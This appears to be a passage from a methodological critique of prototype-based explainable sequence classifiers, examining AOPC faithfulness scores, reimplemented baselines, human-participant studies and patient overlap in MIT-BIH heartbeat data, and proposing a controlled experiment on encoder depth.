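Suppose four units each add 1 to the logit for "negative" and nothing supports "positive". The probability of "negative" is then 0.98. Removing the top unit lowers it to 0.95, removing the top two lowers it to 0.88, and removing the top three lowers it to 0.73. The drops from the original 0.98 are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.25, so the AOPC for this review, which is their average, is about 0.13.

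| Data | SESM | ProSeNet | SelfExplain | Attention model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH heartbeats | 0.232 | 0.186 | – | 0.176 |
| PDB proteins | 0.135 | 0.092 | – | 0.130 |
| Yelp, two classes | 0.480 | 0.375 | 0.379 | 0.363 |
| Yelp, five classes | 0.336 | 0.222 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.412 | 0.208 | 0.287 | 0.267 |

SESM scored highest on all five tasks, about a quarter higher than ProSeNet on heartbeats and twice as high on sentence pairs. ProSeNet also scored below the attention model on three of the five tasks, which is surprising if prototype explanations are supposed to be more faithful.

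### What a low score means

ProSeNet's low scores can't be due to misstated contributions, because each prototype's contribution to the logit is exact. AOPC also depends on how the evidence is spread over the units and how many of them the researcher deletes. In each of these five invented models, the units add a total of 4 to the logit of the predicted class and nothing to the other class, so the predicted class starts at a probability of 0.98. The contributions given in the explanations are exact for all five models.

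| Units and contributions | Units deleted | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units, 1 each | Top 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 units, one of 3.4 and three of 0.2 | Top 3 | 0.38 |
| 40 units, 0.1 each | Top 3 | 0.004 |
| 40 units, 0.1 each | Top 39 | 0.15 |
| 40 units, four of 1 and 36 of zero | Top 39 | 0.45 |

Concentrating the evidence in one prototype triples the score. Spreading it over 40 prototypes brings the score close to zero if the deletions stop after three, but not if they continue until none are left. Prototypes that contribute nothing raise the score, because each deletion made after the useful ones are gone adds the full drop again.

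In SESM, H is the number of heads, which was eight for heartbeats. ProSeNet had 30 prototypes when Zhang and colleagues tested it with people. It is unclear from the formula how many prototypes they deleted from ProSeNet. If they stopped after seven deletions for both models, SESM lost all but one of its pieces while ProSeNet kept 23 prototypes, which would favour SESM. If they deleted 29 from ProSeNet, any idle prototypes would have favoured ProSeNet.

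A less confident model also starts with a lower probability, so it has less to lose. On the sentence pairs, ProSeNet was 6.2 points less accurate than SESM and probably less confident too, which may explain part of the large gap in AOPC. Zhang and colleagues interpret a high AOPC as a sign that the top units matter more and are less redundant. Redundancy is a fault in an explanation, but a redundant explanation can still be faithful.

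Deleting a prototype from ProSeNet doesn't test the link between the prototype and the input, which is the weakest part of the explanation. If we replaced every displayed prototype with a random review but kept the stored vectors, the explanations would become nonsense and the AOPC would stay the same. SESM's score has a different weakness. The network that weights its pieces reads the whole input, so a piece can have a large effect on the output partly because of information from elsewhere in the input.

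A more direct test would be to delete the words that a reader would think explain the match, encode the shortened review again, and compare the drop in similarity with the drop after deleting the same number of random words. In the pizza review, a reader would expect "service is extremely slow" to matter most for the match with "good food but worst service". If deleting "pizza is good" lowered the similarity more, the reader would have misunderstood the match.

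### An unfinished baseline

The comparison also depends on how well Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ProSeNet. They started from the public version by rgmyr, described on its page as needing "troubleshooting / debugging work". On the heartbeats, rgmyr first trained the recurrent encoder alone to about 95% accuracy, then froze it and trained only the prototypes and the final layer. The weights still collapsed onto the normal class. After rgmyr fixed a bug in the diversity term, the model seemed to work on artificial sine, square and sawtooth waves.

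The version that Zhang and colleagues tested avoided this collapse. Its diversity term could still have had a fault despite the high accuracy, because duplicate prototypes needn't change any prediction. Duplicates would lower the AOPC when the deletions stop early, since deleting one copy leaves the other in place. There is no evidence of such a fault.

Zhang and colleagues describe the original implementation as closed, but Ming and Qu link to a code repository for research use. Running both models from their developers' original code would remove this doubt. Zhang and colleagues also left out the segment-based model SCNpro because its code wasn't available. On heartbeats and proteins, the AOPC scores therefore compare SESM with a prototype model that matches whole sequences, but not with one that uses short segments. The text tasks partly make up for this by including SelfExplain, which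 works with phrases.

### What researchers asked people to do

The studies with human participants used very different tasks, and only some required people to predict what the model would do or identify its mistakes.

| Model | What participants did | What the task tests |
|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | Chose the prototype closest in sentiment to a review | Agreement |
| ProtoryNet | Chose the best prototype for a text and rated the difficulty | Agreement and ease |
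| ProtoryNet | Looked for the bad match behind a wrong prediction | Error-finding |
| SESM | Classified heartbeats with and without prototypes | Help with the task |
| ProtoECGNet | Rated each prototype | Approval |
| ProtoSSL | Judged prototypes and matches | Approval |
| ProtoTEx | Looked for propaganda with the model's help | Help with the task, including when the model is wrong |
| proto-lm | Predicted the model's answer | Prediction |

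Agreement and approval are useful for finding bad prototypes, but a person can approve of a match for reasons the model didn't use. Workers in the Proto-lm evaluation had to predict the model's answer, but they could usually have done so correctly by judging the review themselves.

### Agreement with ProSeNet's matches

In Ming and Qu's study, online workers chose one of three prototypes for each restaurant review. The model's closest match was the workers' most popular choice 61.8% of the time, and this rose to 68.2% after the edits to the prototypes.

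Sentiment alone could produce much of this agreement. The two wrong options were random prototypes, and many of them would have had the opposite sentiment. Suppose half of the model's 80 effective prototypes are positive, and the workers and the model always choose one with the right sentiment but otherwise choose independently. The model's match would be the only option with the right sentiment in a quarter of the questions, one of two in half of them, and one of three in the remaining quarter. The expected agreement is

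¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ⅓ ≈ 58%.

With 70 questions, 61.8% is too close to 58% to show that people and the model share a finer sense of similarity. The second round's 68.2% is more encouraging. But participants were asked only about sentiment, so the study didn't test whether they would accept the matches on other grounds, such as a shared complaint about slow service.

Ming and Qu left out questions where most workers chose "none of the above", though these may be the clearest failures. They report a "none of the above" rate of 13.1% in both rounds. If that is the share of questions left out, counting them as failures would lower the model's agreement to about 54% in the first round and 59% in the second.

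The figures for individual workers (66.7% and 69.8%) are probably too high to be a fair standard for the model. Each question had about 12 valid responses, so a worker's own vote helped determine the most popular answer, while the model had no vote. Ming and Qu also excluded workers who agreed with the most popular answers less than half the time.

For the heartbeat prototypes, they report only that two independent cardiologists verified them, without describing the procedure or giving scores.

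### Finding ProtoryNet's errors

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people about ProtoryNet, which matches single sentences, and ProSeNet, which matches whole reviews. The 42 non-technical participants were online workers. The others came from the researchers' university, had at least a master's degree and knew recurrent networks well.

Participants first answered ten questions per model, similar to those of Ming and Qu. Both groups agreed with ProtoryNet's matches significantly more often than with ProSeNet's, and they generally found the choice easier. However, comparing two sentences is easier than comparing two reviews, regardless of how good either model's explanations are.

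The error-finding task is more informative. Hong and colleagues assigned each participant to one of the models, taught them how it worked, then showed them three wrong predictions and asked them to name the prototype responsible. Technical and non-technical participants both did better with ProtoryNet, but the difference was not statistically significant for the non-technical group.

The published examples suggest another reason ProtoryNet's questions were easier. In the garage review that ends with "Unbelievable!", the matched prototypes have sentiment scores of 0.005, 0.198 and 0.683, so a participant looking for the cause of a wrong "positive" prediction could find it from the scores alone.

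The ProSeNet version of the same question is confusing. It lists one prototype that supports "positive", with a similarity of 0.732 and a weight of 0.784, and two that support "negative". By the rule that participants had just learned, the totals are

positive: 0.732 × 0.784 ≈ 0.57
negative: 0.718 × 0.445 + 0.715 × 0.751 ≈ 0.86.

The listed evidence favours "negative", the correct label, but participants had to explain why the model had predicted "positive". One of the "negative" prototypes is also an enthusiastic review of fried chicken. Participants who failed this question may still have understood prototype explanations. With only three questions per model, one question like this could noticeably affect the result.

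### Laypeople and physicians

Zhang and colleagues gave heartbeat prototypes to three people without training in ECG diagnosis. Their average accuracy was 54.3% without help, 61.0% with ProSeNet's 30 prototypes and 69.1% with the pieces that SESM's heads select. The test measured performance rather than opinion, but three people are very few, and the paper doesn't give the number of heartbeats or the spread between participants. Both comparisons use the same 54.3% baseline, which suggests that the same three people used both models' prototypes. If so, practice could have helped them with whichever set came later.

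The participants also saw which pieces SESM had selected from the heartbeat they were judging. Several heads mostly select pieces that point to one class, so the selection can reveal the model's answer. People could then improve by copying an accurate model without learning what distinguishes a premature beat. A fairer test would include heartbeats that SESM gets wrong. In ProtoTEx's study of propaganda, participants did worse with help than without it when the model was wrong.

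The two physicians who rated how well ProtoECGNet's prototypes represent their diagnoses also rated how clear the recordings were.

| Reviewer | Represents the diagnosis | Clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Internist | 3.59 | 4.73 |

The internist found the recordings clearer than the cardiologist did but much less typical of their diagnoses. Sethi and colleagues' confidence intervals are narrow, such as 3.52 to 3.66 for the internist's 3.59, because there were many prototypes. The intervals don't indicate how a third physician would rate the prototypes, and the 0.7-point difference between these two physicians suggests that ratings can vary considerably.

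Sethi and colleagues also excluded ECGs that the reviewers identified as mislabelled. This makes sense when measuring how typical the other prototypes are, but in practice a prototype with the wrong diagnosis would be among the most misleading explanations the model could give. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the explanations improve diagnosis or trust, and they propose a blinded study.

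### Heartbeats from the same patients

The MIT-BIH results need particular caution because about 83% of the beats are normal. Accuracy and average AOPC therefore mostly measure how a model handles normal beats.

The three published accuracies for ProSeNet on these beats range from 95.9% to 97.8%, a difference of about 400 beats in a test set of 21,000. Ming and Qu's figure and Zhang and colleagues' almost agree, but their models made different mistakes. Averaged equally over the five classes, Ming and Qu's original model had 92.6% recall and 85.0% precision, while Zhang and colleagues' rebuilt model had 84.4% recall and 93.8% precision. The original model found more of the rare beats, and the rebuilt one raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy barely reflects this difference, since missing every fusion beat, the rarest type, would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points but average recall by up to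 20 points.

A larger problem is that Ni and colleagues' random split puts beats from the same patients in both the training and the test data, and the other two groups' splits almost certainly do the same. Neither group's paper describes a split by patient. Zhang and colleagues used a version of the data prepared by Kachuee and colleagues. Ming and Qu used 87,000 beats for training and 21,000 for testing, which together are nearly every beat in the database, whereas the standard patient-wise split leaves out four patients, according to *ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network* (2022).

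The database covers 47 people, so with a random four-to-one split between training and test beats, a typical test beat has roughly 1,900 training beats from the same person. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (2022) notes that one patient's normal beats tend to look very similar. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) reports that De Chazal and colleagues showed that models memorise characteristics specific to each patient, which often pushes test results close to 100%.

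Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, warn that some of the strong results for heartbeat classifiers may rely on testing with patients who also appear in the training data. They use different patients for training and testing in their own work. None of the three groups reports testing ProSeNet on new patients, so it isn't clear how much of its accuracy depends on this overlap.

The overlap can affect the explanations as well as the accuracy. The clustering term pulls every training beat towards a prototype. If a test beat is almost a copy of a training beat, the encoder will place it close to the same prototype. The similarity score will then be high even if the prototype comes from someone else and looks rather different. A cardiologist might take a score of 0.95 as evidence that the model can recognise the pattern in new patients, when the beat scored highly only because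 it closely resembles one in the training set.

Researchers could check this by splitting the data by patient and comparing the similarity scores with those from a random split. If the top scores fell sharply for new patients, the close matches in the published figures would be due in large part to the overlap. ProtoECGNet's results are less exposed to this problem because its dataset, PTB-XL, contains 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, so most patients contribute only one.

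### A test of depth alone

To find out whether a deeper encoder makes prototype explanations worse, an experimenter would have to vary the number of layers and keep everything else, including the receptive field, as constant as possible. For filters that move one reading at a time, these four encoders all have a receptive field of 61 readings, or about half a second of heartbeat:

| Layers | Filter width |
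|---|---|
| 1 | 61 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 11 |

Each encoder would use the same prototype layer, number of prototypes, training penalties and patient-wise split, with perhaps ten training runs per depth. With 50 filters in every layer, the one-layer encoder has about 3,000 weights and the six-layer one about 138,000, so a useful control would be a six-layer encoder without the nonlinear functions between its layers. It has as many weights as the ordinary six-layer encoder but can compute only what a single layer could. If its explanations were as clear as the one-layer encoder's and the ordinary six-layer encoder's were not, the nonlinear mixing would be the likely cause of the difference.

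The experimenter could also test recurrence by adding a recurrent encoder that processes each window of 61 readings separately. It could use no more of the signal than the other encoders, so a difference in its explanations couldn't come from using more of the heartbeat.

The experiment would need three measurements:

1. **Localisation.** Nothing outside the 61 readings can affect a match, so the question is how much of the signal inside the window matters. The experimenter could replace the window with a flat line, restore the readings in order of importance, and record how many are needed to bring back 90% of the similarity score. If depth obscures the basis of a match, the deeper encoders should need more readings or more scattered ones.
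2. **Stability.** The experimenter could add a little electrode noise or shift the beat by a few readings and record how often the top prototype changes. Schlinge and colleagues and others have developed similar measures for photographs. A cardiologist should first confirm that the changes don't alter the diagnosis.
3. **Human prediction.** People who can read ECGs would see a new heartbeat, its closest prototypes and the matching segments, and then predict the model's answer. The class labels and weights would stay hidden, because they would give the answer away.

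The model should be wrong on half of the heartbeats in the prediction task, so that people can't score well just by making the correct diagnosis. One control group would see only the heartbeat, and another would see it with random prototypes of the class the model predicted. If the real prototypes helped no more than the random ones, people would be using the prototypes' class label and not their similarity to the heartbeat.

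Participants could also see the same heartbeat with one feature changed, such as a missing P wave, and predict whether the similarity score would rise, fall or stay the same. To answer, they would need to know which features the score depends on. None of the existing studies of sequence models tested whether participants knew this.

The prediction task would need far more answers than most of these studies collected. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct, a study needs about 360 independent answers per group. Answers from the same person or about the same heartbeat aren't independent, so the actual number would be higher. The encoders should also be about equally accurate, since people may find it easier to predict a model that makes sensible mistakes.

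If the deeper encoders did worse on all three measurements, depth itself would be a likely cause of the gap between the explanation and the input. If they did about as well as the single layer, developers would have less reason to avoid deep encoders and more reason to work on receptive fields and on how training with labels groups dissimilar sequences together.
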